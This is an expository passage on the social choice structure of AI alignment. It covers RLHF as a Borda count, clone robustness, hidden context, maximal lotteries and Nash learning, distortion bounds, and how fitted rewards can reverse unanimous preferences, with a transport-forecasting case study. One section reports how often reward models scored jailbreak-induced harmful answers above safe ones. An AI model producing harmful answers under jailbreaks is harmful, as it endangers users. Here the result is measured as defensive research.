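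For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their overall vote shares were within about three percentage points of the reported ones. But in all three elections, Claude predicted men to be more Republican than they were, by 8.5, 9.4 and 10.6 points, and women to be more Democratic. The predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. Asking five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of respondents.

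Adding more men to such an electorate would make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. A different voting rule wouldn't help either, since with two candidates Borda, Copeland and plurality all pick whoever has more votes. Models fitted to each person's own comparisons should be less prone to such stereotypes, but a hierarchical model that pulls its estimates for individuals towards their group's average can make the same mistake about many people at once.

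The remedies that worked changed the predictions themselves. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, without a significant loss of accuracy. Leaving out race instead raised the average error across racial groups by about 40%. An instruction not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community raised Claude's largest error for a racial group in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

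## The voting rule implicit in training one reward score

Developers of language models usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rather than holding a vote. They pool many people's choices between pairs of responses, fit a single Bradley-Terry reward model to them, and use its scores for new responses to train the language model.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. Fitting one score to their pooled choices still resolves the disagreements, and in an idealised case we can prove which voting rule this is equivalent to.

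### Why the fit is a Borda count

Suppose the developers draw two responses to a prompt independently from a finite set, picking response y with probability D(y), and ask a random person to choose between them. Let P(y above z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The idealisation is that the data are unlimited and that each response has its own score r(y), which can take any value. The fit then minimises

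L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y above z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The derivative of this loss with respect to r(y) is

D(y) × Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y above z)],

with the sum now over z. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so every response satisfies

Σ D(z) P(y above z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

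The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins against randomly drawn opponents, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. When all responses are equally likely to be drawn, this share ranks them as a Borda count does. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). Since f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a response has a higher fitted score exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

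In their survey, Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the result for RLHF with a small penalty on large scores. The penalty guarantees that the loss has a minimum.

A real reward model has limited data and computes all its scores with one function, a restriction that can even reverse a unanimous preference. The voting rule also depends on how the data is prepared. Some developers replace the answers on each pair with the majority's choice before training, and Halpern and colleagues note that the trained model then follows the Copeland rule.

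### When a near-copy changes the winner

Borda's weakness to clones carries over to reward models, so the order of two responses can depend on which others the developers happened to sample. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses "p, q, q′" and 40% rank them "q, q′, p", where q′ is a slightly worse paraphrase of q. If only p and q are sampled, p ranks first because 60% of people prefer it. If q′ is sampled too, and each response gets one point for every response ranked below it, q ranks first with an average of 1.4 points to p's 1.2.

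| Response | Borda count without q′ | Borda count with q′ | Fitted score with q′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| q | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| q′ | – | 0.4 | −1.24 |

The reward model scores p above q when the sample omits q′, a paraphrase of q. Adding q′ reverses the order, and the model then predicts that 58% of people would choose q over p, although 60% choose p. This happens because everybody prefers q to q′, and the fit cannot distinguish these easy wins from wins against a strong alternative.

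If people chose between q and q′ at random, q would score only 0.9 and p would still win. But a copy that people can't tell from the original can change the winner when it copies a third response. Suppose 60% prefer p to q, 75% prefer p to x, and 90% prefer q to x. Response p then leads q by 1.35 to 1.30. Adding an exact copy of x raises p's score by 0.75 and q's by 0.9, so q now leads by 2.2 to 2.1.

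Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of copies in a sample says more about the model that wrote them than about anyone's preferences. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore propose that reward learning should be robust to approximate clones. For every set of responses and every tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

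- changes no existing score by more than δ, and
- gives the two near-copies scores within δ of each other.

The definition compares datasets in which the recorded shares match the population's, so that sampling error plays no role. The standard fit fails it.

Their remedy gives less weight to responses in crowded regions. Each response is a point in a space of possible responses, and its weight w(y) is the fraction of that space that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. The weighted loss is

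−Σ w(y) w(z) P(y above z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where λ > 0 sets the size of the penalty on large scores. For example, take a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) gets a weight of 0.395 and leaves the original with only 0.025. The pair's joint weight rises from 0.375 to 0.42, and this increase shrinks as the copy moves closer to the original.

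Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each person's utility changes only gradually with distance and people choose according to a Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, people choose between very close copies almost at random, so the proof doesn't cover the first example, where everyone prefers q to q′. In that example, with weights of 1/2 for p and 1/4 each for q and q′, the weighted Borda scores are 0.55 for p and 0.575 for q, so adding the paraphrase still changes the winner.

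The method also depends on how the designer chooses to measure distance. Procaccia and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the texts' embeddings. Two answers that differ only by the word "not" may be close by this measure, and the weighting would then treat them as duplicates even though they disagree. The designer must also decide which region counts as the space of possible responses.

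To test the idea, Procaccia and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest on the original data, but when the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art scored highest. The weighted fit gave roughly the same scores both times. The researchers created the imbalance on purpose and caution that the test doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

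### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model. The most obvious example is who answered, but the instructions an annotator followed or a passing mood also count.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers utility by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by ten units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2 units, but users choose the response without the information in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives a lower score to the response that includes it.

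This happens because a Borda score averages ranks. To score a response y, we take the share of responses that each person ranks below it, then average these shares over people. A response that would change someone's life therefore counts for no more than one that person slightly prefers to everything else. This can also be an advantage, because a small group with extreme preferences can't outweigh everyone else. The Borda order matches the order by average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, except for some unusual distributions. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order by average utility.

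Their own method, distributional preference learning, doesn't try to recover it. It aims to detect where hidden context matters, by giving each response a distribution of utilities instead of one score. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ(y) and standard deviation s(y), and the loss when someone picks y over z is

−log Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(s(y)² + s(z)²)).

This is a Thurstone-Mosteller model without the assumption of equal variances. A second version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a list of evenly spaced utility values. Both versions treat the utilities of y and z as independent draws, although in a real comparison the same person, with the same hidden context, judges both options.

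Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In the fitted normal distributions, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined. The method detected the mixture without data on which instructions each annotator followed.

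They then used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A cautious variant scores each response by the first percentile of its score distribution instead of the mean. All the models in the table were trained on the combined data.

| Model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
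|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions alone made the problem slightly worse, and the improvement came from penalising responses on which the preference data conflicted. That works for jailbreaks, where the conflict signals danger. In the college example, the same penalty would count against the grant information, because students disagree about it.

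### Lotteries for majority cycles

A single score also ranks the responses in one order, but majority preferences may form a cycle. Suppose 55% of people prefer x to y, 60% prefer y to z, and 70% prefer z to x. The Borda counts of x, y and z are 0.85, 1.05 and 1.10 respectively, so the reward model ranks z first, although 60% of people prefer y to z.

A maximal lottery chooses a response at random, which avoids breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point. The margin M(y, z) is the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every response is at least zero, so that no alternative beats it on average. In the example, the lottery picks x with probability 2/7, y with 4/7, and z, the Borda winner, with only 1/7. Its expected margin against x is 4/7 × (−10) + 1/7 × 40 = 0 percentage points, and its expected margins against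 y and z are also zero.

Von Neumann's theorem on two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss guarantees that such a lottery exists. Here each player names a response and receives its margin over the other's. If one response beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the earlier example, p beats both q and q′ by 60% to 40%, so the lottery picks p with or without the paraphrase.

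Adding an exact copy of an option to a maximal lottery only splits that option's probability between the copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy, however close, can also change the probabilities of other options when the vote is nearly tied. Suppose p beats q by 50.1% to 49.9%, so the lottery picks p with probability 1. If we add a near-copy q′ that beats p and loses to q by the same margin, the probability of p falls to 1/3.

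Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models. Developers can't list every possible response in a table of margins, so they fit a model that takes two responses and predicts which one people prefer. Training then rewards the language model for writing responses that the preference model predicts people would choose over those from other versions of the language model. The goal is a language model that no alternative beats more than half the time. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no other constraint, the result is the maximal lottery.

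### How much average utility each rule can lose

To compare the rules, suppose every person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response, and picks y over z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). A larger β means less noise. At β = 4.6, a person picks a response of utility 0 over one of utility 1 in 1% of cases. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the average utility of the best response divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited comparisons, taking the population for which this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half the average utility of the best response.

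Some distortion is unavoidable when each person answers only once. Suppose β = 4.6 and 2.3% of people have utility 1 for response x and 0 for all the others, while everyone else has utility 0 for x and 0.01 for the others. The minority picks x 99% of the time, and the majority picks the alternative 51% of the time, so x wins half its comparisons. Every other pair also splits evenly. The average utility of x is 2.34 times that of any other response, but the data look the same whichever response is x, so with many responses a guess will rarely find it.

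This ratio is the value at β = 4.6 of

R = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

and Gölz and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries never do worse than R. The logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens out, which gives, for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v.

We let u be the utility of the lottery's response and v the utility of the best response, then average both sides over people. The lottery wins at least half the time against any response, so the averaged left side is at least zero. The best response's average utility is therefore at most R = (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½) times the lottery's.

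Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of R² for Borda, and so for RLHF in the idealised case. Alipour and Goyal (2026) prove a limit of 2R for both Borda and Copeland in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. This is lower than R² once β exceeds about 3.8.

| Chance of picking utility 0 over utility 1 | β | Maximal lottery, R | Borda, R² | Borda, 2R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 | 2.75 |
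| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 | 6.92 |

The limit on Borda's distortion can't be improved much when β is large. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which the distortion approaches β, which is then almost equal to 2R. Borda's worst-case distortion is therefore about twice that of a maximal lottery, though neither limit depends on the number of responses. Plurality does much worse, because many equally good responses can split the vote. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion can grow exponentially with β if there are enough responses.

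These limits for Borda assume that the language model is free to write any response. In practice, developers penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, which can make the loss under RLHF much larger. One example again uses β = 4.6, with three responses, where nearly all comparisons involve z but the original model almost never writes z.

| Group | Utility of x | Utility of y | Utility of z |
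|---|---|---|---|
| 96.5% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.5% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response y beats z in 4.4% of comparisons and x beats z in 4.3%, so the reward model scores y above x. The penalty keeps the language model from writing z often, and it learns to write y, although 71% of people prefer x to y and x has six times the average utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with β, and that it has no limit if developers choose the two responses in each pair jointly instead of independently. Nash learning's loss stays within R in all these cases, measured against the best language model that stays equally close to the original. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF does better when the compared responses come from the same model that developers then train.

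An average over the whole population can still hide large losses for some groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to give different lotteries to people in different, possibly overlapping groups. With enough comparisons, their method achieves the limit R for every group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both figures are far below the losses in the constructed examples.

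### What Nash learning needs for unseen responses

None of these guarantees covers a response that nobody has compared. Brodkey and colleagues work with a fixed list of responses. Gölz and colleagues assume that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison, and treat each prompt separately. With a limited number of comparisons, the error allowed by their guarantee for Nash learning grows at least in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the probability of sampling the rarest response. If developers never sample a response, μ is zero and the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

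Nash learning therefore needs a preference model that predicts comparisons between new responses, just as RLHF needs a reward model that scores them. The preference model's task is harder in one respect, because recorded answers constrain fewer of its predictions. A reward model gives each response one number, and those numbers determine every comparison. In a general pairwise model, the prediction for x against z doesn't have to follow from the predictions for x against y and y against z, which is why the model can represent cycles.

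A maximal lottery also doesn't protect against wrong predictions. If the preference model mistakenly predicts that 51% of people would choose some unseen response over each of the others, the lottery picks that response every time.

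## How a fitted score can reverse a unanimous preference

A Bradley-Terry fit that gives each response its own score never reverses a unanimous preference, and neither does a Borda count. A reward model that computes its scores from features can reverse one, even between responses in the training data.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved this in a setting they call linear social choice. As in the food example, each voter ranks the options by a linear formula with their own weights. An aggregation rule takes these rankings and returns a single weight vector, whose scores rank the options. They ask whether a rule meets two requirements:

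- Unanimity (Pareto optimality): if every voter prefers a to b, a scores higher than b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: the rule returns the majority's ranking, if there is one and some weight vector produces it.

They prove that fitting one linear score by minimising a standard convex loss can violate both. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone-Mosteller likelihoods and the hinge loss of support vector machines. The voters already supply complete rankings, so asking them more questions would not help.

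### Everyone dislikes distance, but the fitted score rewards it

Suppose 60% of the food-donation voters have the weights (2, −0.5) for need and distance, and 40% have (0.2, −1). They rank four recipients. Two of these, r and r′, are equally needy and almost equally far away. The last column gives the scores from a Bradley-Terry fit to everyone's preferences on all six pairs.

| Recipient (need, distance) | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
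|---|---|---|---|
| p = (4, 5) | 5.50 | −4.20 | 0.656 |
| q = (2, 4) | 2.00 | −3.60 | 0.411 |
| r = (1, 1) | 1.50 | −0.80 | 0.150 |
| r′ = (1, 0.9) | 1.55 | −0.70 | 0.145 |

Everyone prefers r′ to r because r′ is closer, but the fitted score puts r first. The fitted weights are (0.095, 0.056), so greater distance raises an option's score. The fit also violates majority consistency, because a linear formula produces the majority's ranking "p, q, r′, r" and the fit returns a different ranking.

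The answers record which recipient each voter prefers, but not by how much. For the larger group, p leads q by 3.5 units of utility and q leads r by only 0.5, yet the data show a 60% majority in both cases. The best fit therefore gives the two pairs similar gaps, 0.24 and 0.26. p is two units needier than q and one unit farther away, while q is one unit needier than r and three units farther away. If the weight on distance were zero, the first gap would be twice the second, and if it were negative, the ratio would be even larger. The gaps can be similar only if the weight on distance is positive.

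If each recipient had its own score, the fit could raise r′ above r without changing any other score. With shared weights, it can do so only by making the weight on distance negative, which worsens the fit on the other pairs. Halpern and colleagues attribute the failure to this coupling. Shared weights let a model score new options, but they also tie all its comparisons together, and a unanimous pair can lie in a direction that has little effect on the total loss.

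Reversing r and r′ matters little because they are only a tenth of a unit apart, but the model uses the same weights to compare new recipients. Between recipients at (3, 1) and (3, 10), it predicts that 62% of people would send the food to the farther one, though nobody would. Leaving r′ out of the data gives similar weights, (0.109, 0.054). The model would then rank all three recipients in its training data as the majority does, and the error would appear only with new recipients.

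### A limit on the weights

The failure can occur even with a single voter, if the fitted weights have to stay small. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a minimal example. A voter with weights (0.5, 1) compares the options x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (−0.01, 0.01). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, so the voter ranks x first, z second and y third. We fit a Bradley-Terry model to the three pairwise preferences in this ranking, but require the weight vector to have length one.

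| Pair | Loss with the voter's weights, scaled to (0.447, 0.894) | Loss with the best weights, (1.000, 0.004) |
|---|---|---|
| x above y | 0.494 | 0.313 |
| x above z | 0.496 | 0.311 |
| z above y | 0.691 | 0.698 |
| Total | 1.681 | 1.322 |

The best weights reverse the voter's preference for z over y. In both pairs that involve x, the options differ mainly in the first feature, so putting nearly all the weight there widens the gaps between their scores and makes the loss on those pairs much smaller. Options y and z are so close together that getting their order wrong adds only 0.007 to the loss. Any weights of length one that don't rank y above z have a total loss of at least 1.495.

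Without the limit, the weights would grow indefinitely, as they do for any voter whose answers fit a linear formula perfectly, and the order would be right. A looser limit would also correct the order. Once the weights can be longer than about 7.5, the pairs involving x contribute so little loss that the best fit puts z above y.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, which the fit uses on the directions that reduce the loss most. A developer can impose such a limit deliberately by penalising large weights, but disagreement among voters also imposes one. If 60% prefer p to q and 40% prefer q to p, a very large gap between the two scores in either direction makes some recorded answers nearly impossible under the model, so the best gap is finite. This is why the food example needed no explicit limit.

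### More flexible scores

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both requirements can still fail when the linear formula is replaced with a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their construction uses three voters, two with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1), who disagree about every pair of options except one. The construction arranges the options so that the fitted score stays close to the polynomial −x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two features. This polynomial falls as either feature increases, although no voter dislikes either of them. All three voters prefer an option slightly above and to the right of the origin to one at the origin, but the fitted score ranks the one at the origin higher.

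The construction needs 8 options for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. The number grows because a polynomial with enough adjustable coefficients could give every option its own score, and the fitted scores would then respect the unanimous preferences among those options. In the theorem, the degree is fixed first, and the set of options is then made large enough to cause a reversal.

They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, when the parameters are bounded. In this case, they show only that unanimity can fail. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the networks behind language models.

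*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that adding features to the representation lets the model distinguish more responses, but can also expose majority cycles among them, which no single score can fit.

### Changing the comparisons

Developers often control which comparisons they collect and how much each one counts, so Hollender and Kraiczy ask which data would make an ordinary linear fit satisfy unanimity, including for options that nobody has compared. With linear utilities, a voter's preference between two options depends only on the direction of the difference between the options' feature vectors. Unanimity over all directions means that whenever every voter prefers a direction, the fitted weights give that direction a positive score.

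If there is any direction on which all the voters agree, the fitted score respects every unanimous preference exactly when its weights are a sum of the voters' weight vectors, each multiplied by a number that is zero or more, with at least one multiplier positive. An average of the voters' weights always has this form. Noothigattu and colleagues average individual models into a summary model, which therefore respects every preference those models share, including preferences about new options. The weights (0.095, 0.056) fail the test because their weight on distance is positive, while every such sum of (2, −0.5) and (0.2, −1) has a negative one. The reversal comes from fitting one model to pooled answers. Averaging separate models avoids it, but requires enough answers from each person to fit a model.

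Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fit to pooled answers also respects unanimity over all directions under these conditions:

- the comparisons cover all directions uniformly;
- all the difference vectors have the same length;
- at least two voters' weight vectors point in different directions;
- the loss function meets mild conditions, which the Bradley-Terry loss satisfies.

With such data, turning the fitted weight vector towards a voter's weights without changing its length always reduces that voter's loss. Suppose the fitted vector reversed some unanimous preference. We could then tilt it towards the direction everyone prefers, keeping its length the same, and bring it closer to every voter's weights. This would reduce every voter's loss, so the original vector could not have been the best fit.

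Uniform directions don't guarantee that the fitted score respects unanimous preferences if the comparisons differ in length. Hollender and Kraiczy give a counterexample with two weighted voters, where the length of a comparison depends on its direction. A developer can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss. In the food example, this step alone changes the fitted weights to (1.67, −0.86), which respect every unanimous preference, including those about new recipients. However, the new ranking is p, r′, r, q, which puts q last even though 60% of voters prefer it to both r and r′.

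The theorem allows this result, since majority consistency can fail even with perfectly uniform data. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is always desirable. If 51% of voters share one weight vector and 49% share another, majority consistency over all directions requires the rule to follow the larger group completely, and to switch to the other group if two percentage points of the voters change their minds. A compromise between the two groups may be preferable.

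For text, uniform coverage is hard to achieve or even define. An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, and stretching one changes which data count as uniform. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for over-represented directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Scaling to equal lengths also has a drawback, because people choose between near-copies almost at random and scaling gives those choices as much influence as clear choices between very different responses. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes that voters always choose the option with the higher utility.

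### A Copeland rule restricted to possible rankings

Another approach is to replace the loss with one that uses only the majority's choice for each pair, instead of everyone's answers. This restores majority consistency in the linear setting, but Ge and colleagues prove that it doesn't restore unanimity. Their proof covers every rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no weight vector produces the ranking that the majority prefers, so the rule has to reverse at least one majority. The rule treats a majority of 51% the same as one of 100%, so the preference it reverses may be unanimous.

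Ge and colleagues therefore give their own rule the list of unanimous pairs as well. It scores each option by the number of majority contests it wins, as the Copeland rule does, and fills the ranking from the top. At each position, it places the option with the highest Copeland score for which some weight vector would

- keep the positions filled so far,
- put this option next, and
- respect every unanimous pair.

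A small linear program can check whether such weights exist, and ranking m options takes on the order of m² of these programs. The rule satisfies unanimity and majority consistency. It also ranks an option first if more than half the voters do, and the winner stays first if a voter moves it up in their ranking.

The rule assumes that each voter's ranking comes from a linear formula. Any one voter's ranking can then be produced by some set of weights and respects all the unanimous pairs, so the rule always has at least one ranking to choose from. Without this assumption, there may be no such ranking. For example, if three options have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear score can rank them only as "0, 1, 2" or the reverse. If everyone's favourite is the middle option, the rule can't fill the first position.

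Its guarantee also covers only the options on the list. In the food example, the rule returns the majority's ranking "p, q, r′, r", but many weight vectors produce that ranking, including (10, −1). With those weights, a new recipient at (3, 6) scores 24 and one at (2, 1) scores 19, although both groups of voters prefer the second. A developer would need more information about the voters to choose, from these weight vectors, one that protects unanimous preferences about new options.

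### A correction for each known option

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption that voters' rankings are linear. They give each known option c a correction of its own, called slack:

score(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c,

where θ is the shared weight vector, x_c the option's feature vector and ε_c its slack. With the right slack, the scores can produce any ranking. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which every unanimous pair and every majority pair is in the right order by at least a small margin. If the majority preferences form cycles, the method first discards enough majority pairs to break them, never a unanimous one.

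A new option has no slack, so only the linear part can score it. Choosing θ to minimise slack can make the linear part worse. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, a single voter ranks four options with feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60 in the order "−1, −2, 60, −3". Minimising total slack requires a negative weight, but the linear part then gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight needs more slack but gets only two wrong. Their second program therefore penalises each pair whose linear scores are in the wrong order or too close together, in proportion to the shortfall.

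The researchers tested this method on data from an experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial, they sampled up to 500 topics and represented each statement by an embedding. The table shows how often the linear scores reversed a majority preference (including unanimous ones) and how often they reversed a unanimous preference. Every row but the last uses embeddings compressed to fewer features.

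| Topics | Features | All pairs, standard fit | All pairs, new method | Unanimous pairs, standard fit | Unanimous pairs, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 31.3% | 28.0% | 14.9% | 13.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 23.4% | 14.5% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 500 | 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 500 | 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 500 | 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The main result, in the last row, is a drop in violations from 17.51% to 1.39%. Nasipuri and colleagues call this a 16.12% reduction, meaning percentage points. Most of the improvement came from pairs the group disagreed on. On unanimous pairs, the standard fit did better in several of the tests with compressed embeddings, by 3.3% to 5.1% with 500 features.

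The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. Both methods had to keep every weight between −1 and 1, but the new one needs only a margin of 0.00001 between two scores, while a Bradley-Terry fit may need large gaps to match the recorded shares. Limiting the weights can itself cause reversals, as the unit-length limit does in Hollender and Kraiczy's example. The Bradley-Terry fit also stopped after at most 100 steps, which may have been too few for 768 weights.

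### How often it happens

The theorems show that reversals can happen, but not that they are common. Their proofs use carefully placed options and voters who disagree about nearly everything except a pair of near-copies. Large groups are also rarely unanimous about anything. Halpern and colleagues accept this, but argue that unanimity is still worth checking because it is the strongest consensus that data can show, and every standard voting rule preserves it when the rule is free to rank the options in any order.

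Unanimity is more common when the voters are a few principles instead of many people. Some developers judge responses against written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and Hollender and Kraiczy treat each principle as a voter. If the fitted score reverses a unanimous preference in this setting, a response can get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

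In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about current practice. They observe that usually at most one person judges each pair of responses, and prove that reward learning then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. But the proof gives every response its own score, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out, so it doesn't address the failure of shared weights. The "majority" on each pair is also one person's answer. If 60% of people prefer x to y, that answer will favour y 40% of the time.

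In the deliberation data, about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, or roughly 750 of the 3,000 pairs in a trial with 500 topics. The standard fit reversed about 17 of these when it used the full embeddings, and its error rate was higher with fewer features. Reversals therefore occur in ordinary data, although some may come from the limit on the weights or from preferences that no linear score could represent.

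The researchers computed all these figures on the pairs they used to fit the models, and they did not test the models on statements left out of the fit. With 768 weights and 3,000 pairs, a method that directly targets reversals can remove many of them without learning anything that applies to new statements.

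## How well predictions hold up on options left out of training

To test whether a preference model works for new options, researchers have to predict people's choices among those options without using those choices, then compare the predictions with what people actually chose. The Moral Machine match rates don't come from such a test, because Noothigattu and colleagues measured agreement with their own fitted models.

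### A railway that had not opened

Economists got an early chance to test a model on a new option when BART, an electric railway, opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in the early 1970s. Daniel McFadden's team surveyed travellers before the trains ran, fitted a model to their choices, and went back in 1975 to see how many used the railway. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, while the model predicted 6.3% and the actual share was 6.2%.

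Kenneth Train, an economist at Berkeley, explains how a model predicts choices involving options left out of its training data in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The model was a logit fitted to data on 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. It had 22 coefficients, for features such as cost, walking time and the number of cars in the household. One minute of walking counted against an option as much as 2.7 minutes on a bus.

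The model treated BART as three new options, since people could reach a station on foot, by bus or by car. Travel times and costs could be calculated for each, but the model also had constants for the effects of unlisted features, and these couldn't be estimated before BART had passengers. For these constants, Train used the bus values, so BART reached on foot got the constant for a bus reached on foot. Because the model assumed the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the three options could be added without refitting it.

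The table gives the share of commuters using each way to work. For the last two columns, Train removed the option of walking to BART and the four people in the sample who had chosen it.

| Way to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
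| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |

McFadden's published figures match the last two columns to the decimal place for every way of travelling. The famous 6.3% therefore appears to leave out everyone who might walk to a station, and Train decided to leave them out after seeing the choices people had made. With all three options included, the model predicted a BART share of 12.3%, 1.8 times the actual 6.8%. That is not much better than BART's own forecast of 258,500 riders for 1975, which ACCESS Magazine compares with an actual 131,400.

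Even the close match is partly luck. The percentages imply a sample of about 635 people, 39 of whom reached BART by bus or car. With so few riders, sampling error alone is about two percentage points either way.

Train investigated three possible causes of the large error. One was the independence assumption, since the three BART options resemble both one another and the two bus options, much like the red and blue buses. The logit overpredicted total public transport use by 37%, while two models without the assumption overpredicted it by 35% and 22%. Train concluded that the assumption was not a primary cause, although the second model's error was about two fifths smaller than the logit's.

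A better explanation is that walking to BART differed from walking to a bus in a way the features didn't capture. The original model had set the constant for BART reached on foot to zero, the value for the bus. When Train refitted the model to choices made after the opening, this constant was significantly below zero. Train found no significant difference between how people valued a minute's walk to BART and a minute's walk to a bus, so the unpleasant car parks around many stations may not be the reason. The missing feature could not have been found from data on buses and cars alone, however much was collected.

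The remaining errors probably came from inaccurate descriptions of the options. The team had calculated walking times for 1975 from a plan for 1980, which included many bus lines that did not yet exist. Average walking times to a bus were 1.78 times as long in the earlier sample, though the bus system had hardly changed. The calculated times therefore made buses seem easier to reach than they were, and the model predicted too many passengers. McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", having overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport.

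The BART study's predictions were fairly good for BART reached by bus or car, which the old features and constants seem to have described well. The prediction for BART reached on foot, which differed in a feature nobody had recorded, was wrong by a factor of 12.

### New recipients for the food-donation models

Lee and colleagues modelled how people voted on food donations and tested the models on recipients that resembled those in training. The voters were three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with one couple counted as a single volunteer. They chose to take part in the study, and nearly all were white. After the initial session of 40 to 50 comparisons, 13 of them made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their models.

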